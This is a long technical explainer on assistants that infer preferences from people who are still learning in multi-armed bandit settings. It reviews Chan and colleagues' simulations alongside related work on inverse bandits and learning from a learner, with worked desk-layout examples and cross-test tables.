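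Forced trials would rescue both learners, and this assistant differs from the one in Proposition 2 only in lacking them. Suppose the assistant sets up the new layout on day 10 whatever the greedy person proposes. With probability 0.8 the day goes well, their estimate rises to 0.50, and they propose the new layout from day 11. The old layout is then ahead by nine proposals to one, so the assistant does not switch until day 18. The person loses about 5 good days in total to the delay, instead of 0.35 a day forever. If day 18 goes badly, the person goes back to proposing the old layout and needs another forced trial, so the trials must never stop.

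### Why the errors do not average out

An expert's slips are independent, so each proposal is separate evidence, and the slips soon become a small minority. A learner's mistakes depend on what they have seen so far, so after one unlucky day they can make the same mistaken proposal a hundred times. Chan and colleagues call such errors "stateful and self-reinforcing".

In the desk example, the greedy person who had a bad first day has proposed the new layout once and the old one nine times by day 10. An assistant that assumes a noisy expert with ε = 0.1 puts the odds that the old layout is better at more than ten billion to one, and watching for longer only makes it more confident in its mistake. An assistant that knows the person is greedy can tell that all nine proposals of the old layout follow from the one bad day. It is only 70 per cent sure that the old layout is better, and further proposals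 don't change that figure.

The learner's underestimates also last longer than their overestimates. Someone who overrates a layout keeps using it and soon finds out that it is worse than they thought, but someone who underrates a layout stops using it and gets no evidence that would correct them. A person alone can still correct an underestimate by experimenting. An assistant that chooses which layout the person uses also determines what they learn, and if it filters out their experiments, it removes the only source of correction.

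Chan and colleagues conclude that the usual models of human error in research on recommendation, preference learning and human-robot interaction describe learners badly. But a proof about one carefully chosen bandit cannot show how often this matters, and *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* reports near-optimal guarantees for greedy behaviour in some settings with very many arms. Simulations are needed to estimate how much harm the expert assumption does in a typical bandit.

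### Two trained assistants side by side

For the simulations, Chan and colleagues trained neural networks as assistants, which could learn subtler strategies than counting. They illustrate the difference between these assistants with one sample run for a noisy expert and one for an epsilon-greedy learner. Both runs use the assistant-first arrangement, which makes it easy to tell when the assistant is exploring and when it is watching.

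With the epsilon-greedy learner, the assistant explores, observes and then exploits, as before. It skips exploration with the expert, because an expert has nothing to learn and their first choice is already good evidence.

If an assistant designed for experts met a learner, it would observe the person's choices before they had tried any of the options. The person could only guess, and the assistant would mistake the guess for a settled preference. This is why the plan for an expert fails in Chan's tea-or-coffee example.

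### Worse than no help for four learners out of five

In the main comparison, the person proposes and the assistant decides, as usual. Chan and colleagues paired each type of learner first with an assistant trained for that learner's own rule, and then with the assistant trained for a noisy expert. The table gives the change in total reward relative to no help. Each average is over 100,000 runs of a four-armed bandit with 50 rounds. Always pulling the best arm would earn 40 on average.

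| Who is choosing | Assistant trained for their own rule | Assistant trained for a noisy expert |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift learner | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampler | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible-limit learner | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisy expert | +1.46 | +1.46 |

The last row agrees with Proposition 1. A noisy expert acting alone loses 1.5 on average over 50 rounds, and the assistant recovers almost all of that loss.

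For four of the five learners, the assistant that expects an expert is worse than no assistant. The epsilon-greedy learner suffers most, probably because, as at the desk, random picks are its only way of exploring and an assistant built for an expert discards them. The win-stay-lose-shift learner's regret is about 9.2 with this assistant, compared with 3.5 with the right one. Assuming an expert is also worse than no help in almost every case in the turn-taking and assistant-first arrangements.

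The small differences are less reliable than the large ones. An assistant that always pulled whatever the person proposed would score zero in every row, yet the one trained for the Gittins index learner lost 0.71. Chan and colleagues attribute this to imperfect training. The large number of runs averages out luck in the rewards but not flaws in the trained assistant, so the Thompson sampler's loss of 0.19 could easily come from training alone. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later*, Chan recalls using a standard POMDP solver to confirm that some of the trained assistants were optimal, but only in some of the project's environments. The losses of 1.97 and 3.95 are much larger than the known training error, and the theory predicts losses of this kind.

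### The upper-credible-limit exception

The upper-credible-limit learner gained 1.28 from an assistant that took them for an expert, about half the gain from an assistant with the correct model of how they learn. Chan and colleagues report this exception but do not explain it.

This learner's errors may resemble an expert's slips. The rule adds fresh noise to every choice, and the experiment set the noise high, with a softmax temperature of 4. If the rule multiplies the scores by 4, a lead of 0.2 makes an arm only 2.2 times as likely to be chosen. If it divides them by 4, as is normal for a temperature, the lead hardly matters. Much of the loss would then come from independent noise, which an assistant built for an expert is good at removing.

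The bonus for uncertainty may also protect this learner from getting stuck. If the assistant keeps pulling one arm, the person becomes surer about that arm but keeps proposing the others, because their bonuses stay large. An epsilon-greedy learner ignores uncertainty and proposes a neglected arm only by chance. The Thompson sampler also keeps returning to arms it is unsure about, and it lost the least of the four learners that lost. However, the Gittins index rule rewards uncertainty too, and its learner lost 1.50. That learner was already close to optimal, so the assistant could improve their choices only a little but could make them much worse.

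Both explanations fit the table. If the noise explains the gain, a less noisy upper-credible-limit learner should gain less from the expert assistant, or even lose. If the bonus explains it, removing the bonus should turn the gain into a loss even with the noise unchanged. Chan and colleagues used only one setting of each, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

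## What choices reveal under different learning rules

An assistant that acts on a wrong model of how a person learns also changes what that person learns next. An observer that only watches can still misread the person's choices but cannot affect their learning, so we can use this case to study how a wrong learning rule affects inference alone. In this task, called the inverse bandit, the observer sees which arms the person pulls but not the rewards.

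### Adding up the rewards the observer cannot see

To update its beliefs about the arms, the observer needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the pulls it saw for each possible set of arm values. It has to consider every reward sequence that could lie behind those pulls and add up the probabilities. Write $H$ for the probability that the assumed rule gives to a pull after a given history, and $r_s$ for the reward in round $s$, which is 1 or 0. Then

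$$P(a_1,\ldots,a_t \mid \mu) = \sum_{r_1,\ldots,r_{t-1}} \; \prod_{s=1}^{t} H(a_s \mid a_1, r_1, \ldots, a_{s-1}, r_{s-1}) \; \prod_{s=1}^{t-1} \mu_{a_s}^{r_s}(1-\mu_{a_s})^{1-r_s}.$$

The first product is the chance that the learner makes these pulls after these rewards, and the second is the chance of the rewards themselves. The last reward drops out because no later pull depends on it. Five pulls therefore have 16 possible reward sequences, and fifty have more than 500 trillion. But the observer can merge sequences that leave the learner with the same counts.

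Suppose someone has two new desk layouts and starts with flat beliefs about both, so a good first day and a bad one are equally likely. They use the first layout on Monday and again on Tuesday. The evidence that Tuesday's choice gives about whether Monday went well therefore depends on how much more often a learner following the assumed rule would repeat a layout after a good day than after a bad one.

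After a good Monday with the first layout, a Thompson sampler holds a Beta(2,1) belief about that layout's success rate and a flat belief about the second's. The learner draws a rate from each belief and chooses the layout with the higher draw, so they repeat the first layout with probability 2/3. After a bad Monday, the probability is 1/3. An epsilon-greedy learner with ε = 0.1 estimates the first layout's success rate as 0.67 after a good Monday and 0.33 after a bad one. They compare this with 0.50 for the untried layout, and repeat the first layout with probability 0.95 after a good Monday and 0.05 after a bad one. A win-stay-lose-shift learner repeats it only after a good day. An observer who gives probability $p$ to a good Monday estimates the first layout's success rate as $\frac{2}{3}p + \frac{1}{3}(1-p)$.

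| Assumed rule | Chance of a repeat after a good Monday | Chance of a repeat after a bad Monday | Odds that Monday was good | Estimate for the first layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2 to 1 | 0.556 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.95 | 0.05 | 19 to 1 | 0.650 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 1 | 0 | Certain | 0.667 |

The estimates differ by only 0.11, but the observers' confidence in them differs much more. When a Thompson sampler repeats the layout, Monday was bad one time in three. An observer that assumes epsilon-greedy puts this chance at 5 per cent. One that assumes win-stay-lose-shift rules out a bad Monday, and nothing the person does later can change that. The opposite error, assuming Thompson sampling when the person follows win-stay-lose-shift, is milder. The observer allows for a bad Monday that cannot have happened, so it learns less from the choice than it could,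 but it doesn't infer anything the choice doesn't support.

An observer draws the most unsupported conclusions when it assumes the person is a noisy expert. With ε = 0.1, it gives odds of 361 to 1 that the first layout is better and lowers its estimate for the second from 0.50 to 0.33, although nobody has tried the second. Under any of the three learning rules, its estimate for the second layout stays at 0.50, and the chance that the first is better is only between 56 and 67 per cent.

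If the person uses the first layout on Wednesday too, the observer must weigh four possible histories. Under Thompson sampling, it assigns a probability of 60 per cent to two good days, 20 per cent to a good day then a bad one, 10 per cent to a bad day then a good one, and 10 per cent to two bad days. The estimate rises to 0.625, compared with 0.695 under epsilon-greedy and 0.75 under win-stay-lose-shift.

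In principle, the observer could use the same likelihoods to work out which rule the person follows, but three days are far too few. After the first pull, the probability of two repeats is 0.28 for a Thompson sampler, 0.33 for a win-stay-lose-shift learner and 0.39 for an epsilon-greedy learner. With two arms, no sequence of pulls can rule out win-stay-lose-shift, because the observer can take every repeat as a sign that the previous pull succeeded and every switch as a sign that it failed.

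### Five pulls from a four-armed bandit

Chan and colleagues measured how much worse an observer's inferences become when it assumes the learner is an expert. They simulated observers that saw five pulls in their four-armed bandit. For each type of learner, they computed one posterior with the correct rule and one with the noisy-expert model, then scored each by its log-density at the true arm values. The uniform prior scores zero, so a negative score means the observer would have done better to ignore the pulls.

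| Who is choosing | Score with the correct rule | Score with the expert model |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift learner | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampler | 0.02 | −0.23 |
| Upper-credible-limit learner | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index learner | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisy expert | | 1.55 |

The expert model scores lower for every learner, and for three of the five it scores below the prior. The paper's text names only the epsilon-greedy learner and the Thompson sampler as cases below the prior, but the score it reports for the upper-credible-limit learner is the lowest of all. Even with the correct rule, five pulls from a Thompson sampler or an upper-credible-limit learner reveal almost nothing, so for these two the right model helps by stopping the observer from drawing conclusions.

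The table probably understates the damage. A win-stay-lose-shift learner pulls the same arm five times running with probability 1/5, and in three-eighths of those cases another arm is in fact the best. When that happens, the exact expert posterior has a natural log-density of −16.7 at the true values. Such cases have a total probability of 0.075, so they lower the average by 1.25. The most an expert model can score in any case is 1.39, for correctly singling out one arm in four, so the average for this learner cannot exceed 0.03. The table gives 0.13, and changing the base of the logarithm does not remove the conflict. Chan and colleagues approximated the posteriors by random sampling, and estimating a density from samples tends to smooth out such extremes. The table's exact figures are therefore not credible, though the direction of the effect is.

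These scores also don't predict which learners do worse with an assistant trained for an expert. The expert model scores better than the prior for the win-stay-lose-shift and Gittins learners, but both did worse with that assistant than with no help. The expert model scores worst for the upper-credible-limit learner, the only one the assistant helped. One likely reason is that the score covers the values of all four arms after five pulls, whereas help over 50 rounds depends mainly on finding the best arm.

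### What a learner reveals about the worse arms

In that experiment, five pulls from an expert revealed more than five pulls from any learner. But someone who always pulls the best arm shows only that the other arms are worse, however long the observer watches. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) shows that the way a learner abandons an arm can also reveal how much worse that arm is.

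Their simplest case is a successive-elimination learner, which pulls all remaining arms in turn and drops an arm once its average falls two margins of error below the leader's. In a task of $T$ rounds, the margin after $n$ pulls of each arm is $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$. When the learner drops an arm, the difference between the averages has only just reached two margins, so the observer can calculate it from the time of the arm's last pull. If $T$ is 10,000 and the learner drops an arm after pulling it 1,000 times, the arm is worse than the best by about 0.27.

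A similar method works for an upper-confidence-bound learner, who always pulls the arm with the highest sum of average and margin. When this learner switches from a worse arm to the best one, the two sums are nearly equal, so the averages differ by about as much as the margins do. In both cases, Guo and colleagues assume that the observer knows the average reward of the best arm, though not which arm it is. Without that assumption, the method gives only the differences between the arms' average rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change the learner's choices.

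How accurate can any such estimate be? Let $n_i$ be the number of times the learner pulls a worse arm $i$. For bandits with rewards of 0 or 1 and averages between 1/4 and 3/4, Guo and colleagues prove that there is always a second bandit such that, in at least one of the two, any estimator has an expected error of

$$E\,|\hat\mu_i - \mu_i| \;\ge\; \frac{1}{16}\,\min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{E[n_i]}},\,1\right).$$

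Here $E[n_i]$ is the expected number of pulls in the first bandit. The bound would hold even for an observer who saw every reward, because estimating an average to a given accuracy takes a minimum number of samples, and pulls of other arms provide no information about this arm.

A good learner reveals little about bad arms, because the most efficient learners pull a bad arm only about $\log T$ times. To halve the bound on its error, the observer needs four times as many pulls of that arm, which means raising $T$ to the fourth power. An observer that has watched for 100 days would have to watch for 100 million days. With two arms, the regret is the number of bad pulls times the gap $\Delta$ between the arms, so the smallest possible error is proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta/E[R(T)]}$ and shrinks as the learner gives up more reward.

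The two estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit, so their error goes to zero, though slowly. In 100 simulated runs with two arms, Guo and colleagues found that the mean squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret. With four arms, the worst arms were the hardest to estimate. They also tested the method on a search for the best way to charge a battery, using simulated lifetimes fitted partly to real measurements. The estimates for the rejected charging protocols improved as the search went on.

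All of this depends on knowing the learner's rule. Guo and colleagues give the example of an explore-then-commit learner, who pulls arms at random for about $T^{2/3}$ rounds and then stays with the arm that has the best record. This learner is no-regret, but the random pulls carry no information about rewards, and the final choice shows only which arm had the best record. So no method can reliably recover every arm's value from every no-regret learner. The observer also cannot accurately estimate the gaps by counting pulls and applying the usual formula $n_i \approx C\log T/\Delta_i^2$. The constant $C$ varies from arm to arm, so the error in the estimated gap does not shrink with time.

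A wrong parameter does less damage than a wrong rule here. If the elimination learner's margins are half as wide as the observer thinks, the observer overestimates every gap by a factor of two. The observer can still tell that one arm is twice as far behind as another, which is often enough. However, people randomise their choices, unlike elimination and confidence-bound learners. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem.

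### Recovering beliefs without knowing the exact rule

Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, study randomised learners and do not require the observer to know the exact rule. They try to recover the learner's current beliefs about the arm values, which drive the choices, rather than the true values.

In their main setting, rewards follow bell curves, and so do the learner's beliefs. Write $m_a$ for the learner's estimate of arm $a$ and $\sigma_a$ for their uncertainty about it. The method uses a reference rule that resembles Thompson sampling but is easier to invert. It picks arm $a$ with probability

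$$q_a = v\!\left(\frac{m_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right),$$

where $v$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The observer reverses the calculation in three steps.

1. It estimates the probability $q_a$ with which the learner picks each arm.
2. It calculates $\sigma_a$ from the number of pulls. For bell-curve rewards, uncertainty doesn't depend on what the rewards were, but the observer has to know the learner's starting uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are.
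3. It applies the inverse of $v$ to each probability and multiplies by $\sigma_a$, which gives $m_a - \kappa$. Subtracting one arm's result from another's removes the unknown $\kappa$ and leaves the gap between the two estimates.

Suppose a learner is choosing between two arms, with a starting uncertainty of 1 for each and reward noise of 1. After three pulls of arm A and one of arm B, their uncertainties are 0.50 and 0.71. If they now pick A 80 per cent of the time, the inverse normal curve gives 0.84 for A and −0.84 for B. Their estimate for A is therefore higher than their estimate for B by 0.84 × 0.50 + 0.84 × 0.71, or about 1.02.

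The observer's estimate of the gap is right only if the learner follows the reference rule. If a Thompson sampler with these uncertainties picks A 80 per cent of the time, the true gap is 0.73, and the observer overestimates it by 40 per cent. Yet the two rules produce similar choices at that gap, where a learner following the reference rule would pick A 73 per cent of the time instead of 80.

The problem gets worse as the learner becomes more certain. Misjudging the probability of A as 81 instead of 80 per cent changes the recovered gap by 0.04, but mistaking 98 per cent for 99 changes it by 0.33. Petriconi and colleagues therefore recover a gap only in rounds when the learner picks an arm other than their most-pulled one, and both arms have at least some minimum probability. Let $d_q$ be the largest difference between the actual and reference rules in the probability of any choice, and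 $d_m$ the largest difference in the gaps between estimates, given the same history. If $d_q$ is less than half the minimum probability, then

$$\text{average error} \;\le\; c\, d_q\, B_T + d_m,$$

where $c$ depends on how steep the inverse curve is over the allowed range, and $B_T$ goes to zero over time if the learner is no-regret. A Thompson sampler who starts from the same beliefs as the reference learner also updates them in the same way, so $d_m$ is zero and only the difference in choice probabilities matters.

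This guarantee is weaker than it looks because the average includes every round and counts an error of zero whenever the observer recovers nothing. As the learner settles on one arm, such rounds become the majority, so the average falls even if the recovered gaps get no more accurate. Petriconi and colleagues saw this in simulations with four arms and 2,000 rounds, in which they applied one reference rule to Thompson sampling, two other randomised rules and a second version of the reference rule. The average over all rounds fell, while the error per recovered gap levelled off.

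Those simulations gave the observer the learner's exact choice probabilities, which someone watching a real person would not have. In another experiment, the learner updated their beliefs only once every 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, and the observer estimated the probabilities by counting the choices made between updates. With four arms and 20,000 rounds, the paper's formula guarantees an error of at most 0.09 at 95 per cent confidence for batches of 500, and at most 0.04 for batches of 2,000. But people may update more often than this. Someone trying out desk layouts, for example, may change their mind every day. For learners who update continuously, Petriconi and colleagues tried counting the last 20, 50 or 100 choices. They offer no guarantee for this method, because the probabilities can change while the observer is counting.

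An assistant that knows exactly what someone believes about their options may still not know which one they would like best. For example, the person who gave up on a new layout after one bad day might have come to like it. The assistant therefore also has to judge how much evidence the person's belief is based on.

### Learners in tasks with many steps

In many tasks with several steps, what happens at each step depends on earlier actions, and an observer may see what happens as well as what the person chooses. Someone watching a driver learn a new circuit, for example, sees where the car goes, even if the driver's satisfaction stays hidden. Giles and Chan (2020) use this extra information in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*. For each candidate reward function, their observer simulates a learner who has had the same experiences as the person and found them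 as rewarding as that function implies. It then checks which simulated learner best predicts the person's next actions. The observer doesn't need to sum over unseen rewards, because it can calculate them from each candidate function.

When outcomes are visible, a learner's choices can reveal more than an expert's. In one example, action A usually produces an apple and action B a banana, but with probability ε the fruit is swapped. The observer wants to know which fruit the person prefers. If the preferred fruit is worth 1 and the other 0, a Boltzmann-rational expert with β = 2 chooses the action more likely to produce their preferred fruit 83 per cent of the time at ε = 0.1 and 60 per cent at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.5 the actions are equivalent, so the choice reveals nothing about the preference.

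A learner's first choice is a guess and reveals nothing either. But the observer sees which fruit the guess produced and whether the learner then repeats the action or switches. If the learner repeats it 80 per cent of the time after a fruit they like and 20 per cent after one they don't, the observer is 80 per cent sure of the preference after the second choice, whatever the value of ε. The observer learns from the change in behaviour, which a settled expert never shows.

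Giles and Chan confirmed this in an environment where four different reward functions lead to identical expert behaviour. Experts with β = 5 revealed nothing about which function was right in 500 demonstrations, while learners with the same β let the observer identify it with near certainty. In small, randomly generated environments, a single demonstration from a learner revealed less than one from an expert, but many demonstrations from a learner revealed more in total. This is because a learner reacts to a series of different experiences and reveals something new each time, while an expert keeps repeating much the same evidence.

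Whether learners or experts reveal more depends on how noisy their choices are. In a five-by-five gridworld, where the demonstrator moves around a board with two rewarding squares and a hole, learners could reveal more than experts at β = 2. Experts revealed more at β = 10, when both chose more reliably. Experts also revealed more in the five-pull bandit, but the observer can't see the outcomes in that task, so a change in behaviour is much harder to interpret.

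Giles and Chan used the same gridworld to test wrong models of the demonstrator. Each of the two rewarding squares could be worth 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, so there were 25 possible reward functions and the true one had a prior probability of 4 per cent. The demonstrator was either a Boltzmann-rational expert or a Q-learner, which estimates how good each move is and updates the estimate after every attempt. When the observer mistook either one for the other, the probability it assigned to the true reward function was still barely above 4 per cent after 181 demonstrations.

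The early demonstrations did the most harm. Each later attempt was more informative under the expert model, because by then the learner behaved much like an expert. But the observer multiplies the evidence from all the attempts together, so the later ones have to outweigh the early misreadings. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before researchers collect demonstrations. That works for a game or a robot arm, but it is less useful when the person is learning what they like, because the assistant is supposed to help during that period.

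Assuming the wrong parameter for the learning rule did much less harm. In a second test, the observer knew that the demonstrator was learning but not how they assigned credit for a reward. In TD(λ) learning rules, a learner with λ = 0 updates each move using their current estimate of the next position. A learner with λ = 1 uses the rewards that actually followed, and values in between mix the two. When the demonstrator's λ was 0.5, the observer gave the true reward function a probability of at least 20 per cent for any assumed λ from 0 to 0.8. The observer did as badly as when it assumed an expert only with the most mistaken values of λ, and even then it gave the true reward function a higher probability than the prior did.

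A probability of 20 per cent is five times the prior, but the observer still put 80 per cent on wrong answers. The test was also easy, because λ was the only thing the observer had wrong. It had the correct β, the learner's correct starting estimates and the correct speed at which the learner updated them. The test shows tolerance for error within one family of learning rules, but it does not show that an observer built for Q-learning could interpret someone who follows win-stay-lose-shift.

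In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) tested an observer on learners outside the family it assumed. They built on a 2019 method by Jacq and colleagues, who introduced the problem as "learning from a learner". Ramponi and colleagues say the earlier method assumes that each version of the learner's behaviour is better than the last, and they object that people make mistakes and sometimes get worse before they get better.

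Their own method assumes only that the learner adjusts their behaviour in the direction that most quickly increases expected reward. Describe the behaviour at stage $t$ by a list of numbers $\theta_t$, and let the reward be a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $w$. The assumption is then

$$\theta_{t+1} - \theta_t = \alpha_t\, G_t\, w,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the size of the step and $G_t$ contains the effect of each small change in behaviour on each feature. The observer first estimates the $\theta_t$ from the actions it sees at each stage, then looks for the weights and step sizes that best explain the changes. With accurate estimates of $G_t$, it can recover the weights from a single step. With noisy estimates, it needs to see several.

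Ramponi and colleagues tested their own method and that of Jacq and colleagues on four simulated learners in a gridworld with five kinds of terrain. Only one learner followed the assumed gradient rule directly. Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the reward weights for all four, while the method of Jacq and colleagues failed on the gradient learner and needed more observed steps for two of the others. So an observer that assumes the wrong update rule can sometimes still infer a learner's rewards if it relies mainly on the direction in which behaviour is changing.

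In two simulated robot tasks, the new method found a useful reward function both times, while the older one failed once. This comparison is less even because Ramponi and colleagues gave the new method a short list of hand-picked reward features, while the older method had to fit a neural network. Both methods also need a batch of demonstrations from each stage of learning. A simulated learner can provide these by pausing and repeating its current behaviour as often as needed, but a person usually learns something from every attempt.

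## Training against one learning rule and testing against another

Chan and colleagues trained one assistant for each of their six simulated people, then paired every assistant with all six to see how a wrong learning rule affects the help itself.

### How training builds in a rule

The assumed learning rule shapes these assistants only through the simulated person they practise on, who follows that rule. Each assistant is a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one round to the next. In each round it receives the arm it last pulled and the arm the person now proposes, and outputs a probability of pulling each arm. Training repeats four steps.

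1. The program draws a success rate between 0 and 1 for each of four arms.
2. It plays 50 rounds with these arms. The simulated person proposes an arm by the assumed rule, the network chooses which arm to pull, and the person sees the reward.
3. It does this 5,000 times, with new arms for each run.
4. It adjusts the network so that pulls followed by more reward than expected become more likely.

Chan and colleagues went through this cycle 100 times for each assistant, which makes 500,000 runs or 25 million rounds.

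The last step uses a policy gradient. Write $w$ for the network's adjustable weights and $\pi_w$ for the probabilities it outputs. The program changes $w$ in the direction

$$\sum_t \hat A_t \, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_t),$$

averaged over the 5,000 runs. The advantage $\hat A_t$ is the reward from round $t$ onwards minus a prediction of it. Suppose the person proposes A, but the network pulls C, to which it gave a probability of 0.3, and the rest of the run brings two more successes than predicted. The update then raises the network's score for C in proportion to 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and lowers the scores of the other arms. A single run is mostly luck, hence the large batches. The version that Chan and colleagues used, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much one update can change the probabilities.

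Because the advantage includes later rewards, training can favour a pull that lowers the reward in the current round. Trying a neglected arm often has this effect, but the simulated person learns from it and may make better proposals afterwards.

Calculating the advantage requires the rewards, which an assistant in use would never observe. The program has them because it simulates the arms. The network never receives them as input, so after training it needs only the person's proposals and its own pulls. Training fits the network's interpretation of proposals to the learning rule used in the simulation. No simulated person followed a different rule, so training did not teach the network to detect someone who does.

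Chan and colleagues chose this method partly for speed. A planner that reasons explicitly about the person's hidden record takes much longer to make each decision, and running 36 pairings 100,000 times each requires 180 million decisions.

### Thirty-six pairings

Each number in the full cross-test table is the change in total reward over 50 rounds, compared with the same person choosing alone. The columns show which person the assistant practised on.

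| Who is choosing | Epsilon-greedy | Win-stay-lose-shift | Thompson sampling | Upper-credible-limit | Gittins index | Noisy expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy learner | +2.13 | −0.60 | −2.18 | −2.20 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift learner | +0.94 | +3.75 | +0.80 | +0.10 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampler | +0.33 | +0.66 | +0.60 | +0.44 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper-credible-limit learner | +1.76 | −1.19 | +2.51 | +2.43 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
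| Gittins index learner | −1.09 | −0.28 | −0.77 | −0.85 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Noisy expert | +0.24 | +1.17 | +1.24 | +1.28 | −3.09 | +1.46 |

Each row shows how one kind of person does with each of the six assistants. The Thompson sampler, for example, gains 0.60 from the assistant trained for Thompson sampling and loses 1.53 with the one trained for the Gittins rule. Each column shows how one assistant does with different kinds of people, as would happen with a product whose designers had settled on one rule. On the diagonal, the assistant was trained for the rule the person uses.

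Numbers in the same row are directly comparable because the learner's unaided score is the same throughout. Comparing numbers within a column needs more care because the learners' unaided scores differ. The win-stay-lose-shift learner has a regret of about 7 when working alone and the Gittins learner only about 3, so an assistant can reduce regret by far more for the win-stay-lose-shift learner.

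Averaged over the five learners, the right rule adds 1.64, a wrong learning rule subtracts 0.24, and the expert model subtracts 1.27. These averages weight the simulated learners equally, which may not reflect how common each rule is among people.

### The paper's claims and its numbers

Chan and colleagues conclude that assuming the human is learning, even by the wrong rule, generally gives lower regret than assuming the human is an expert. The table has 20 pairings of a learner with an assistant trained for a different learning rule. In 16 of them, the assistant has lower regret than the expert-trained assistant does with the same learner. The exceptions are the Gittins-trained assistant with three of the learners, and the win-stay-lose-shift assistant with the upper-credible-limit learner.

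Assuming the human is an expert usually does harm, so an assistant can beat that assumption without helping. The assistant did better than no assistance in only nine of the same 20 pairings. An assistant with the wrong learning rule is usually better than one that ignores learning, but in these simulations it was slightly more likely to hurt than to help.

The paper also states that the epsilon-greedy learner gains only from an assistant trained for that rule. This holds in the row, where the matching assistant adds 2.13 to the reward and every other assistant lowers it, by between 0.11, which is close to no effect, and 3.95.

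In the other direction, the assistant trained for epsilon-greedy helps all four suboptimal learners, as the paper says. The gains are uneven, however. The win-stay-lose-shift learner gets a quarter of what the matching assistant would add, and the upper-credible-limit learner gets nearly three-quarters. The Gittins learner is already close to optimal, and loses 1.09. (Whether a designer should choose this assistant when the rule is unknown is a separate question, which depends on how much weight the worst case deserves.)

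The upper-credible-limit learner gains 0.74 from the assistant trained for the Gittins learner, so Chan and colleagues overstate the harm when they write that this assistant hurts performance "across the board".

### Transfer in one direction

How well an assistant transfers between two learning rules depends on which rule it was trained for, so the similarity of the rules can't by itself explain the results. In the table, the assistant trained for epsilon-greedy adds 0.33 when it helps a Thompson sampler, while the assistant trained for Thompson sampling subtracts 2.18 when it helps an epsilon-greedy learner.

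The five learning rules form ten pairs. In five pairs, an assistant trained against one rule helps a learner who follows the other, but does harm when the rules are swapped. In two pairs, both involving Thompson sampling, the assistant helps in both directions. In the remaining three, all involving the Gittins rule, it does harm in both directions. A symmetric measure of how similar two rules are could not reproduce this pattern, because whether the assistant helps can depend on which of the two rules the designers assumed.

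### What could explain the losses

Chan and colleagues don't explain the individual numbers. Simple calculations suggest how the losses could arise, but nobody appears to have checked them against what the trained networks do in the main setup.

The assistant may misread the person's signals. In his thesis, Chan found that an assistant trained for win-stay-lose-shift learned to use the person's reactions as a direct substitute for the reward. Suppose such an assistant helps an epsilon-greedy person at the desk who has had two good days with A and has not tried B or C. The person started from flat beliefs, so they now estimate A at 0.75 and B and C at 0.50 each.

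The assistant sets up C and the day goes well. This raises the estimate for C only to 0.67, so with ε = 0.1 the person proposes A with probability 0.93, and the assistant concludes that C failed. If it had set up A instead and the day had gone badly, the estimate for A would have dropped to 0.60, but the person would again have proposed A with probability 0.93, and the assistant would have recorded a success. Both errors favour the layout the person already prefers. C needs three good days in a row to overtake A, and the assistant may well give up on it before then.

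Misreading the learner does not always do harm, though. The same assistant adds 0.66 for the Thompson sampler, the best result in that row. A Thompson sampler also tends to repeat an arm after a success, so an assistant that takes a repeat as a sign of success is right more often than not. The assistant subtracts 1.19 for the upper-credible-limit learner, possibly because that learner chooses with a lot of noise and the assistant would take every random switch as a sign of failure.

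Another possible cause is that the assistant explores too little on the person's behalf. This probably explains why the epsilon-greedy learner loses most with the expert-trained assistant. That learner's next-largest losses, 2.18 and 2.20, come with assistants trained for Thompson sampling and the upper-credible-limit rule. People who follow those two rules return to uncertain arms on their own, so their assistants can focus on filtering out noise instead of arranging trials.

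The two columns for these assistants are also within 0.16 of each other in five of the six rows, so training may have produced nearly the same strategy twice. In the sixth row, the win-stay-lose-shift learner gains 0.80 from one assistant and 0.10 from the other.

The last row is a clue to what the epsilon-greedy assistant does differently. It adds only 0.24 for the noisy expert, 1.22 less than the expert's own assistant. In this bandit, a wrong arm yields 0.4 less than the best one on average, so trying each of the three wrong arms once would reduce the total reward by 1.2. That fits an assistant that makes sure every arm is tried once, even with a person who has nothing to learn, but other strategies could reduce the reward by the same amount. The sample runs do show an assistant exploring for an epsilon-greedy learner, but only in the arrangement where the assistant goes first. Chan and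 colleagues published their code, so other researchers could retrain the assistants and count how often each one pulls an arm that the person has not proposed.

### The assistant trained for the Gittins learner

A third candidate is early commitment, in which the assistant settles on an arm after a few proposals and ignores later ones. Someone who follows the Gittins rule makes no random picks, so an assistant trained with them might learn to trust a few proposals completely and then do badly with people who pick more randomly.

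The noisy expert's result counts against this. The Gittins-trained assistant lowers the expert's reward by 3.09, on top of the 1.5 the expert loses alone. The total loss of about 4.6 is equivalent to pulling an average wrong arm in 11 or 12 of the 50 rounds, although the expert proposes the right arm in about 46 of them. An assistant that pulled the expert's first proposed arm in every round would be right 92.5 per cent of the time and lose 1.5 on average, the same as the expert alone.

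The network may instead be receiving sequences of proposals that were absent from its training. When a Gittins learner drops an arm for an untried one, they don't return to the dropped arm while any other arm remains untried, unless the assistant pulls the dropped arm again. All untried arms share the same index, which was at least as high as the dropped arm's when the learner switched, and an arm's index can change only when someone pulls that arm.

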